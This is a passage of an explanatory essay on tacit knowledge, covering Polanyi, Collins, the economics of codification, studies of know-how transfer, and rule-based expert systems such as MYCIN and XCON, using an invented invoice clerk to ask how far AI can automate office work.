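# Tacit knowledge and AI: whether experience can be written down and passed to machines, and what that means for automating office work

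## What is tacit knowledge, and how does it differ from a documented procedure?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in practice but has not stated, or cannot state in full. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term in the middle of the twentieth century, and sociologists, economists and management researchers have since used it in different senses. Its counterpart is explicit knowledge, which someone has set down in words, numbers, diagrams or code. Codification means turning knowledge into a stored form that others can use without the person who holds it. Experienced office workers rely on a good deal of uncodified knowledge, and how much of their work AI systems can take over depends partly on whether those systems can acquire it.

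Take a clerk who approves supplier invoices at a mid-sized building firm. She is invented, but her written procedure resembles what many accounts departments use:

1. Compare the invoice with the purchase order and with the record of what arrived.
2. Check that the firm has not already paid an invoice with the same number.
3. Pass any difference of up to 2 per cent, and query anything larger with the supplier.
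4. Get approval from the manager whose budget will pay.
5. Schedule the payment.

A newcomer could follow the written procedure on the first morning and get most invoices right. After eleven years, the clerk knows things that are not in it. Every few months, one haulage company bills twice for the same load, and the duplicate check misses the second invoice because it has a new number. The operations director approves whatever reaches him, so when the clerk has a doubt she phones the site foreman instead. Most small mismatches are rounding or a fuel surcharge, but occasionally one makes her stop and ring the supplier, and a few of those invoices have turned out to be fraudulent. If a colleague asks what was wrong with the invoice, she can only say that it didn't look like one of that supplier's.

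Much of this is local knowledge, meaning facts about a particular firm, client, place or moment that mainly the people on the spot know. The haulier's habit is a fact that would fit on one line, but her ability to spot a bad invoice is much harder to write down. People call both "tacit", which causes a fair amount of the disagreement about tacit knowledge.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. The clerk knows that the limit is 2 per cent, and she knows how to approve invoices. Ryle argued that skill is more than a stock of facts, and that people can act intelligently without first recalling a rule and then applying it, because applying a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If applying one rule well required a second rule, applying the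 second well would require a third, and so on without end. At some point a person must be able to act well without consulting a rule.

The 2 per cent rule is a small example of the problem, because it doesn't settle whether a delivery charge counts towards the difference. The firm could write another rule to settle that, but a clerk would then have to decide what counts as a delivery charge. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, makes a similar point with Polanyi's example of a map. However detailed the map is, the traveller still has to work out where she is on it.

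So anyone who uses a written procedure, whether the newcomer or the clerk, must be able to tell which line applies. But this does not explain why the clerk can spot a bad invoice and yet cannot say how.

### Polanyi: attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge starts from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*, quoted in Tsoukas). *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains this by distinguishing between focal awareness, which is of whatever a person is attending to, and subsidiary awareness, which is of the clues they rely on while doing so. Someone who feels their way in the dark with a stick notices at first how it jerks against their palm. With practice, they feel the tip touching things instead. They still depend on the jerks, but their attention is now on the object at the far end. Polanyi thought that face recognition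 and scientific discovery have the same structure.

On Polanyi's account, the clerk relies on many details (the wording of a line, the day the invoice came, how this supplier usually rounds) while attending to the invoice as a whole. Focusing on the details one by one changes what she is doing. Polanyi gives the example of a pianist, who can paralyse himself by concentrating on his fingers. This would be one reason why experts give little detail when asked to explain a judgement.

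Another reason is that a person may never have been able to identify the clues. Polanyi cites experiments from around 1950 in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify them when asked. Eriksen disputed the result but, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. Reacting to nonsense syllables is very different from processing invoices, and Polanyi himself said he would have relied on the experiment less if he had not already had better-documented evidence for his view.

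The economist Michael Piore spent years watching factories install new equipment. Engineers or vendors ran the machines at first, then gradually handed them over to workers with less formal training. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*, Piore reports that these workers had great trouble putting what they did into words and seemed to understand the job differently from the engineers who designed the machine. They often adapted the equipment. If he is right, the designer's blueprint did not fully describe the operator's job even on the first day. These are one observer's field impressions, without a count of how often this happened, though he saw much the same thing over several decades.

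Polanyi also held that a complete list of the clues would not be enough. A cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the angle of imbalance, but nobody learns to ride from this formula. Someone who memorises a driving manual still has to connect its words with the pedals and the wheel, and by the time they drive well they have mostly stopped thinking about the text. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

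People can pass on knowledge they cannot put into words. Medical students, for example, learn to read lung X-rays after weeks of struggle. Polanyi argues that each student discovers, through their own effort, something the teacher could not have told them and that the student cannot then explain either. The difference between what can be stated and what can be learned matters as much for machines as for students. The economist David Autor uses the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty programmers have in automating tasks that people can do but cannot describe.

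### Three reasons for silence

Harry Collins, a sociologist who first studied how laboratories learn to build a new kind of laser, thinks Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than it is. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* restates Polanyi's "unthinkable" claim more simply: marks on paper mean nothing until someone interprets them. Collins also thinks the word "tacit" conflates three kinds of knowledge, which he calls relational, somatic and collective.

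Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Either someone is keeping it secret, or the person who knows it does not realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The clerk's knowledge of the haulier is of this kind.

Somatic tacit knowledge is the ability to do something physical, such as balancing on a bicycle, without being able to describe how. Collins thinks people could in principle make both relational and somatic knowledge explicit. Polanyi's formula for balancing on a bicycle makes a small piece of somatic knowledge explicit, even if it doesn't help the cyclist.

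Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals get it by taking part in the group's life. A martial artist could win a fight by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move, because which moves are right depends on what practitioners accept. Similarly, Collins says machines can do much of a master baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable is collective. He does not think anyone can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning by small steps from what people know now. He declines to predict beyond that, and allows that some genius might explain social life tomorrow.

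An invoice clerk needs very little somatic knowledge, so applying Collins's scheme to office work mainly means asking how much of the tacit knowledge is relational and how much is collective, which is hard to tell from outside. Collins points out that the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them, since people learn each kind by spending time with someone who knows. A newcomer who sits beside the clerk for six months will pick up both the haulier's trick and a feel for what the building trade regards as sloppy rather than crooked, and may well attribute both to "experience".

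### The cost of writing it down

Economists have been more suspicious of the idea. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) criticized other writers for inferring that knowledge could not be written down merely because nobody had done so.

As Kimble describes their scheme in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they put aside knowledge that people cannot articulate at all as "not very interesting", and they say little about knowledge that a group has recorded and refers to. They concentrate on the knowledge in between. Some of it is written in a manual that the group knows so well that no one opens it. The clerk checks for duplicate numbers without thinking, and a visitor could easily mistake step 2 of the procedure for intuition. In other cases no manual exists because people agree about how to do the work and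 no dispute has ever forced them to spell it out.

Cowan and colleagues argue that whether people write such knowledge down depends on the perceived costs and benefits. Those costs go beyond the writing itself. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides codification into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it, and then writing the messages. Kimble adds the cost of upkeep, since every new entry has to fit with the old ones and may introduce new terms. He reports that the investment can bring increasing returns where the work is stable, but that returns are more likely to stay flat where the work depends on constantly shifting dealings between people.

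Knowledge is codifiable, in this sense, if someone could codify it at a cost worth paying, even if no one has. The range of codifiable knowledge therefore changes with that cost. Cowan and Foray already thought in 1997 that new technology was generally lowering it.

The economists' argument has two weak points. Kimble observes that they say a lot about costs but mostly take the benefits for granted. He also doubts that a firm can always choose which part of its knowledge to write down. If Polanyi is right that explicit knowledge works only together with tacit knowledge, the firm cannot value the two separately, and the part it leaves out may be what made the written part usable. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early efforts recorded how the company thought people should do the work and left out what they had learned in practice, which later proved vital. Still, the cost argument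 seems to fit a lot of what the clerk knows, though it helps little with the invoice that "didn't look right", the case the economists set aside.

### The bread machine

The most influential account in management is also the most optimistic. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), argued that firms create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms. They named four conversions:

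- socialisation, from tacit to tacit, as when an apprentice watches and imitates a master
- externalisation, from tacit to explicit, when someone finds words, models or metaphors for what they know
- combination, from explicit to explicit, when people put separate bodies of written knowledge together
- internalisation, from explicit to tacit, when people absorb what they have read until it becomes habit

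Nonaka and Takeuchi's best-known case is a home bread-making machine that the Japanese firm Matsushita launched in 1987. Tsoukas reprints their account at length. An early prototype made poor bread, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel to learn how he kneaded. She failed repeatedly at first, and neither she nor the baker could explain the technique. The engineers then came to the hotel and kneaded dough themselves. Tanaka eventually described the movement to them as a "twisting stretch" and told them when the propeller should turn faster or more strongly. After a year of trial and error, the team fitted ribs inside the case that held the dough back so that the propeller stretched it. Nonaka and Takeuchi report that the machine's bread matched the baker's in quality.

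For Nonaka and Takeuchi, Tanaka had converted tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas says that this misreads Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as a set of rules already in the baker's head that nobody has articulated yet. On Polanyi's account, the particulars of a skill function only while the person relies on them to attend to something else. When Tanaka reflects on her kneading, she is no longer kneading, and she can report only the technical part of the skill, while the rest shows only in the bread. Tsoukas still thinks practitioners can benefit from talking about their work, because remarks such as "look at this" and "try it that way" can draw their attention to features of their own practice that they had stopped noticing. He reads "twisting stretch" as a reminder of that kind.

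Tsoukas's reading of Polanyi seems better than Nonaka's. Nonaka later described tacit and explicit knowledge as the ends of a continuum, but Kimble judges that this still differs fundamentally from Polanyi's view. Even so, Tsoukas's objection weakens the practical claim less than it may appear to. Matsushita's machine made bread with a propeller and some ribs, which is not how a baker does it, so the company could do without the baker's skill. Similarly, a firm can automate invoice approval without a full account of what the clerk knows if some other method reaches the right decisions often enough. How often that happens is an empirical question, and one success story told by the people who proposed the theory cannot settle it. Collins's point about the baker also still applies, because somebody had to decide that the machine's loaf was good enough.

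### Why the clerk's knowledge is not in the procedure

These accounts conflict partly because they are based on different examples. Most of the clerk's knowledge fits one of them, and it can be sorted by why it was never written down.

An experienced clerk who can spot a bad invoice could name a few of the clues she uses if pressed, but by Polanyi's argument she relies on more than she can name. Some of this knowledge is probably collective in Collins's sense, since it depends on what people in the trade regard as normal. Interviews will recover only some of it. A record of the invoices she stopped and the ones she let through might reveal more.

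The clerk could explain the haulier's double billing and would tell anyone who asked, but no one has. Her manager doesn't know there is anything to ask, and she has dealt with it for so long that she no longer thinks of it as information. This kind of knowledge is the easiest to recover, and also the kind that outsiders most easily mistake for deep expertise.

Some knowledge could be written down but isn't worth the effort. Suppose the firm has four hundred suppliers and most of them have some quirk. One always leaves off the order number, and another bills under the name of its parent company. Recording each quirk takes ten minutes and might save a colleague two minutes a year, and somebody would have to maintain the list. The clerk and her manager are sensible to rely on her memory, at least while keeping a written record takes this much work.

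The clerk deliberately withholds what she knows about the director's signature. She could write "he approves everything without reading it" in a single line, but has obvious reasons not to. She may also keep to herself a few shortcuts that make her hard to replace. Collins classes both secrets and things no one thought to mention as relational knowledge, but a firm has to handle them differently. Better questions can uncover the knowledge about the haulier, but the clerk won't reveal the director's habit if she expects to suffer for it.

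Some of what she knows would be out of date once written down, such as who is standing in for whom this month and which suppliers are halfway through changing their billing systems. Kimble describes writing a codebook for such knowledge as chasing a moving target. Piore compares tacit knowledge to a language, whose grammar scholars can describe but which outgrows the description as people keep speaking it. People who commit fraud also adapt, so a written list of warning signs may lose its value faster than a list of suppliers' quirks.

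A piece of knowledge can move from one case to another. For example, if the haulier fixes its software, an accurate note about its double billing becomes misleading. How much knowledge falls into each case matters more than exactly where the boundaries lie. A week of good questions would recover much of the clerk's advantage over a newcomer if most of it is knowledge nobody asked for. If most of it can't be put into words, the same week would produce little more than a longer manual.

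### Some terms from AI

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time, by estimating what should come next. It gets this ability from training, in which software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training on chosen examples, such as several thousand past invoices with the clerk's decision on each. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. To process an invoice, it might open the file, look up the order in the accounts system and write to the supplier.

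The context window is the amount of text a model can use at once, including its instructions, any documents it has opened and its own work so far. Putting a document there does not change the numbers inside the model, so when the task is over, the model no longer has access to the document unless someone supplies it again.

Training on public text teaches a model what accounts departments do in general, but not about the haulier, because nobody has published anything about it. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) likewise argues that models used for software engineering at large companies have learned the public conventions of programming but none of the private ones, and that more training on public text will not close the gap. According to the paper, an agent tends to guess and break a house rule, an employee corrects it, and the agent then breaks another rule it had no way to learn. Each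 round fills the context window with failed attempts and corrections, and models perform worse as irrelevant material builds up. Context windows have grown from thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) to millions, but they are still limited, and someone has to decide what goes into them. One common way to supply a company's private conventions is an agent skill, a folder of written instructions that an agent reads when it takes on a particular kind of task.

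## How well does know-how pass from one worker to another?

An AI system that has learned part of the clerk's job should be compared with the person who would otherwise take over from her, who will also have learned only part of it. Sociologists and economists have studied how know-how passes between people in physics laboratories, large companies, a call centre, a car plant and small German firms. Some knowledge failed to pass because people could not have written it down. In other cases nobody had asked for it or nobody had a reason to share it, which is usually easier to fix.

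### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. Nobody else had got a gas laser to run above about half of atmospheric pressure, because at higher pressures the electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The device was fairly small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

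In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had learned to build one.

Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that did build one had all been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser. This contact was usually through visits and phone calls, but in four of the twelve links he mapped, someone moved between the laboratories for a longer period. Interviewees twice described failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who had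 "all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Collins concluded that written documents do not transmit skills of this kind. But his interviews revealed several reasons why the papers were not enough, and only some of them involved knowledge that was hard to write down.

The builders often did not know which details mattered. One laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist spotted this only because of his previous experience. For another model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had cut the shapes roughly from templates and filed them down, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One sentence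 could have explained that rough shapes were good enough, but the people who wrote the instructions didn't know this. Collins thought that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

The early articles were also written to establish who had got there first, not to teach anyone. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Many of the British laboratories saw each other as competitors and held things back in person too. They often answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing else, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The main exception was a government laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon, which was so far ahead that it had little to lose by helping. In Collins's later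 scheme, all of this withheld knowledge is relational.

A better test of documents would be to give a thorough manual to people who could not phone its author. Collins mentions a later article that came close to such a manual, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. One American university laboratory was working from it when he wrote. Its members first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether their laser would work. He also acknowledged that he had picked an unusually suitable case, since the field was too new for anyone to have learned its skills as a student.

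A laboratory skill can take much longer than this to pass on. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western laboratories could not repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

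### What slows transfer inside a company

Good methods often fail to spread within a company too, even though colleagues should have fewer reasons for secrecy than rival physicists. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, reports that one unit of a company frequently performed twice as well as a comparable one, and that he had seen gaps of up to ten to one.

To find out what gets in the way, he surveyed 122 attempts to copy a practice from one unit to another. They involved 38 practices, such as software development procedures and a method of costing, at eight companies that included Chevron and Rank Xerox. He sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party, and got 271 back. Respondents described how much trouble the transfer had caused, from the decision to go ahead to routine use, and answered questions about nine possible barriers.

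Szulanski analysed the answers with canonical correlation, which weights the barriers and the measures of trouble so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87. The barrier with the largest weight (0.53) was the recipient's lack of "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise, take in and apply new knowledge. This ability depends largely on what the recipient already knows. Next came causal ambiguity (0.34), where people can't say exactly why the practice works, and a distant or laborious relationship between the two units (0.33). Unwillingness had much smaller weights, at 0.18 for the recipient and 0.05 for the source.

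Szulanski concluded that barriers to do with knowledge hinder the transfer of know-how more than a lack of motivation does. Managers at the time tended to blame jealousy between divisions, poor incentives and a dislike of ideas from elsewhere, and he concluded that they were mostly wrong.

His data support this less firmly than the weights suggest. Because many respondents skipped questions, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. When he left out the measure with most of the missing answers, he could use 142, and the same three barriers ranked highest, but he warns that the smaller weights, such as the 0.05 for unwilling sources, may not be stable. The companies in the survey had also made sharing good practice a priority, and his sample included few abandoned transfers, so a unit that quietly kept its methods to itself would probably not appear in the data.

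Some of the correlation may also come from the wording of the questionnaire. One question about trouble was whether the recipient knew what to ask the source, which is close to asking about absorptive capacity. The questions on causal ambiguity covered both whether people could explain a failure and whether useful manuals existed. If nobody can explain the failure, the knowledge may well be tacit in Polanyi's sense, but a missing manual may only mean that nobody spent the time writing one. Szulanski counts a distant relationship as a knowledge barrier, but it is also an obvious reason for not asking the source.

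The finding on absorptive capacity is still believable, partly because it fits the laser case, where laboratories with more relevant expertise tended to need fewer visits. It applies less directly to the invoice clerk, because Szulanski told the companies to leave out any practice that one person could carry out alone.

### Asking a better seller for advice

Surveys cannot easily show whether know-how fails to spread because workers won't ask for it or because those who have it won't share it. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, ran an experiment to test this at an American call centre whose agents sell television, phone and internet services to customers who call in. Calls go to agents at random within each division, so lasting differences in revenue mostly come from the agents themselves. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 per cent more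 per call than one at the 25th. The spread was just as wide among agents with above-average tenure, so time in the job had not evened out their performance.

In the summer of 2017 the researchers gave each of 653 agents in two offices a randomly chosen partner for four weeks, with some agents changing partners every week. What happened next depended on the agent's sales manager, because the researchers assigned whole teams at random to one of four groups:

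- 158 agents had structured meetings. Each filled in a worksheet about their own strengths and difficult calls, put the same questions to their partner and wrote down the partner's advice. Those who handed in the sheet could talk again over a free lunch.
- 135 agents competed with their partner for weekly prizes, worth about $50, for raising their joint revenue per call.
- 174 agents had both the meetings and the prizes.
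- 186 agents had a partner and saw the pair's results on a screen, but got nothing else.

A further 83 agents in a distant office knew nothing about the experiment and served as a second comparison group.

During the four weeks, revenue per call rose by 24 per cent among agents with meetings and by 13 per cent among those with prizes. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. When the prizes stopped, agents who had received only prizes immediately fell back to the level of the comparison groups. Twenty weeks later, agents who had attended meetings were still selling 18 to 21 per cent more. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues more cautiously report gains of more than 15 per cent, again lasting at least twenty weeks.

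The prizes seem to have made people try harder for a month, while the meetings taught them something. The results by partner support this. Weaker sellers gained most when they met a stronger one, and these pairings closed about 82 per cent of the original gap between weaker and stronger sellers in the months afterwards. Pairing weaker sellers with each other closed about 30 per cent. The stronger sellers did not lose sales by helping.

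Much of the advice was simple enough to write on a worksheet. Partners suggested, for instance, quoting the full price before mentioning the sign-up discount, or waiting to hear what the caller needed before offering any discount. Between 72 and 82 per cent of the worksheets contained concrete advice, while others had only encouragement such as "stay positive". Agents who had recorded concrete advice improved more in the long run. The researchers treat that comparison as exploratory because they did not randomly assign who received concrete advice.

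Interviews suggested that the agents had not asked for advice before because asking was socially awkward. One agent said she would never have had the courage to approach her partner, one of the company's best sellers, if the experiment had not paired them. The researchers could not tell whether the awkwardness came mainly from shame, fear of looking incompetent or something else. The agents did know whom to ask, since 93 per cent of those surveyed could name three of the top sellers in their division and office. They also expected advice to raise their pay, and the researchers estimated that they had been missing out on $35 to $43 a week. Reluctance to share doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because the meetings worked without any reward for the person giving advice.

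This is the clearest evidence that useful know-how can go unshared simply because nobody asks, but know-how may be easier to share in call-centre sales than in other work. Each call is short, the firm measures every agent's results, and agents can try a new pitch within minutes. Helping a colleague also rarely affected an agent's own commission. Workers whose experience protects their jobs have more reason to keep what they know to themselves.

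The experiment also doesn't show how much the conversation itself mattered, because no group received someone else's completed worksheets without meeting that person. A closer test is a study of customer-support agents who received AI suggestions based on records of past chats.

### Learning that stays with the plant

People and organisations often get better at a task by repeating it, which economists call learning by doing. Jovanovic (1995) puts the gains at between a few percentage points in some individual activities and tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes. He warns that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from early spending on training workers, bringing in extra engineers and getting new equipment to run properly. He still thinks learning by doing matters a lot, but a falling cost per aircraft does not by itself show that the workers have become more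 skilled.

The workers who discover improvements may not be the ones who keep that knowledge. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed data from a major carmaker's assembly plant to study how the plant acquired knowledge and where that knowledge ended up. They found that workers were important in the learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. They argue that this fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

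Suppose a worker notices that a certain clamp scratches the door panels. She may learn to hold the panel at an angle, but that knowledge is lost when she leaves. If she instead reports the problem and an engineer changes the clamp, her successor will make good doors without knowing there was a problem. The accounts department could deal with the haulier in a similar way, by changing the duplicate check to compare loads and delivery dates as well as invoice numbers. A new clerk, or an AI system doing the same job, would then need to know less.

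It is uncertain how far this applies to offices. A car plant repeats hundreds of processes many times and can measure what happens after it changes one. A firm may catch a fraudulent invoice only once in several years, and it may never learn about the ones it paid. It is hard to build a better check from so few cases, and until the firm has one, the clerk's judgement is the only safeguard.

### When a worker dies

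A clerk who resigns can train her successor before she leaves and answer questions by phone afterwards, but an unexpected death prevents both. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses German social security records to study about 34,000 such deaths at firms with fewer than 30 employees. It excludes workers who had been in hospital or off sick for a long time in the previous five years, and compares each firm with similar firms where nobody had died that year.

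If a firm could easily hire someone just as good, a worker's death should not change what it was willing to pay everyone else. In the study, the remaining workers earned about 0.6 per cent more in the year after a death and were more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay came to about €4,241 per firm, or 13 per cent of what the average deceased worker had earned in a year. Most of it went to people in the same occupation, who were presumably the closest substitutes. After the death of a manager or a specialist, colleagues in other occupations earned less, which suggests that their work had depended on that person.

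Jäger and colleagues fitted a model to these pay changes in which hiring is expensive and firms raise wages to keep their staff. They estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary. The lower figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra earnings came from longer hours. In surveys, firms typically report spending about one month's pay on hiring and training a worker.

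This is the cost of replacing a whole person, so it includes finding and training a new employee and paying the others enough to stay, as well as the lost know-how. The records lack suitable productivity data, so they can't show how much worse the work became. The researchers also followed firms that kept the same identification number over time, so a business that folded after losing a key person would probably be missing from the results.

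The estimated costs were higher where the local market had few workers in the dead person's occupation. This suggests that the costs came more from a shortage of trade skills, which a new employee could bring from another firm, than from the loss of local knowledge. A building firm in a large city could probably find another experienced invoice clerk within weeks, but she might well learn about the haulier only after paying it twice.

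## Why could earlier software not take over work that people could not describe?

For most of the history of computing, a firm that wanted software to do part of a clerk's job needed someone to specify what the software should do in every case. A new employee can use common sense to fill gaps in a written procedure, but a conventional program does only what its instructions cover, so people kept doing the work that nobody could describe. Managers had begun trying to write down what workers knew long before they had computers.

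### Taylor's planning room

In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor proposed that managers gather the "traditional knowledge" of their workmen and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae". Until then, machinists had mostly decided how to do their own jobs. Taylor moved planning to a separate office, which wrote out each man's task at least a day ahead, usually with full instructions on the method and the time allowed. A man who finished on time earned 30 to 100 per cent more than his ordinary wage. The records for an ordinary machine shop filled thousands of pages.

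Taylor's first example is the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company, where the men in a gang of about 75 each loaded about 12½ tons a day. He calculated that a first-class man could load 47. He picked a worker he calls Schmidt, raised his pay from $1.15 to $1.85 a day, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift and when to rest. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded 47½ tons on the first day and practically never fell short in the next three years.

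Even if that is accurate, it has little to do with recording what workers knew. Taylor based the schedule on his study of the work, and he had also chosen an unusually fit man and paid him more. The instructions could leave out how to grip the iron or keep one's footing on the plank because Schmidt could already do both. Taylor did not expect workmen to write such instructions themselves. He thought a man who found a quicker method would almost inevitably keep it secret so that he could earn more than the others.

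### Turning a specialist's judgement into rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University tried to write down the judgement of physicians in a form a computer could apply. Their program, MYCIN, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a bacterial infection. It was an early expert system, a program meant to solve difficult problems as well as a specialist would. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them. Specialists can change a rule without anyone rewriting the engine.

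One of MYCIN's rules, number 36, amounts to this:

> If the organism is Gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN mostly worked backwards from the question it had to answer:

1. The goal is to identify the organism, so the engine finds every rule that ends with an identity, including rule 36.
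2. To use rule 36, it needs the stain, the shape and whether the organism is anaerobic. It looks for other rules that would settle these, and asks the doctor for whatever it cannot work out.
3. If all three conditions hold, it adds support for *Bacteroides* and combines this with the support from other rules.
4. After trying the relevant rules, it keeps the organisms with enough support and recommends drugs that cover them.

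The 0.6 is a certainty factor. The builders asked physicians how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion *h* once they knew the evidence *e*. In terms of probability, the answer is roughly

(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)).

A factor of 0.6 moves the belief 60 per cent of the way to certainty, so a doctor who had thought *Bacteroides* 20 per cent likely would now think it 68 per cent likely. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders concede that their attempt to justify these numbers with probability theory was flawed, and that the factors also reflected how important it was to treat the organism. But the physicians didn't need to be precise, because four or five degrees of strength were enough.

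The builders called the process of getting an expert's knowledge into such a program "knowledge engineering." Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, both Stanford physicians, stated rules at regular meetings, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly showed them what the program would do with those rules. This was easier than asking them for a complete account of how they chose a drug, because a specialist who cannot list everything he relies on can often still recognize a wrong answer.

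### What expert systems achieved

MYCIN did well in a blind test. Yu and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, asked eight infectious disease specialists to rate treatments for ten patients with meningitis without telling them who had prescribed what. The specialists judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty members. The test covered only ten cases. It also started from written case summaries, so somebody had already examined each patient and decided what to record. The builders planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

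XCON, also known as R1, was used daily to check customers' orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation, add or replace parts where necessary, and draw diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that the company's manufacturing division had used it regularly since January 1980. The company had earlier failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

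SID, another system at the same company, used rules from several expert designers to produce 93 per cent of a processor's logic gates. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* reports that the combined rules often produced better designs than the experts could.

So expert systems could match specialists, and sometimes beat them, but only on some kinds of problem. According to MYCIN's builders, a suitable problem had a fixed list of possible answers (MYCIN knew the names of 120 organisms) and a limited vocabulary for describing each case. It was also hard enough that experts needed time to reason about it instead of seeing the answer at once. That last condition excludes much of what Polanyi had in mind, such as recognising a face. It would also exclude the clerk's feeling that an invoice doesn't look like that supplier's usual ones.

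### Why gathering rules became the bottleneck

The builders of expert systems found it much easier to apply rules than to get them. MYCIN worked with simple methods of inference, but its medical knowledge was not "precise, complete, or well codified", and experts disagreed strongly about how to state it. The builders concluded that people had to build a large knowledge base bit by bit, correcting rough first attempts. This difficulty became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

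Earlier software failed partly because it lacked knowledge so ordinary that no specialist would think to mention it. MYCIN's builders had to add a rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Without it, the program could ask a series of pointless questions about a man before it reached the clause about pregnancy. This is an extreme case of what Collins calls mismatched saliences. Interviewing people is unlikely to fix the problem, because a program can lack any of the countless things that adults take for granted.

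The rules also left out why they were true. A MYCIN rule might record a definition, a cause, a statistical pattern or a specialist's rule of thumb, but the program treated them all the same way. Leaving out the reasons mattered less for diagnosing a patient than for changing the rules later. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, William Clancey argued that the rules depended on deeper knowledge about diseases and about how to approach a case, and that making this knowledge explicit would help people understand and modify the system.

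Even a successful system could need a lot of upkeep. XCON had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980, and people trained in expert systems had to correct and extend them before the company could depend on it. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Digital kept bringing out new products, and each brought new constraints on which parts fit together. XCON saved Digital $25 million a year, so the upkeep was probably worth it. Few office jobs involve so many similar decisions, and a building firm with four hundred suppliers could not employ a team to keep updating rules about each supplier's quirks.

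### Do experts follow rules at all?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought there was a more basic problem than the effort of collecting rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, argued that people rely on rules mainly while they are learning. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor names. Several stages later, an expert driver recognises the situation from long experience and does what normally works. On this view, when an engineer presses an expert for rules, the expert gives the ones they learned as a beginner, and a program built from those rules will be competent at best.

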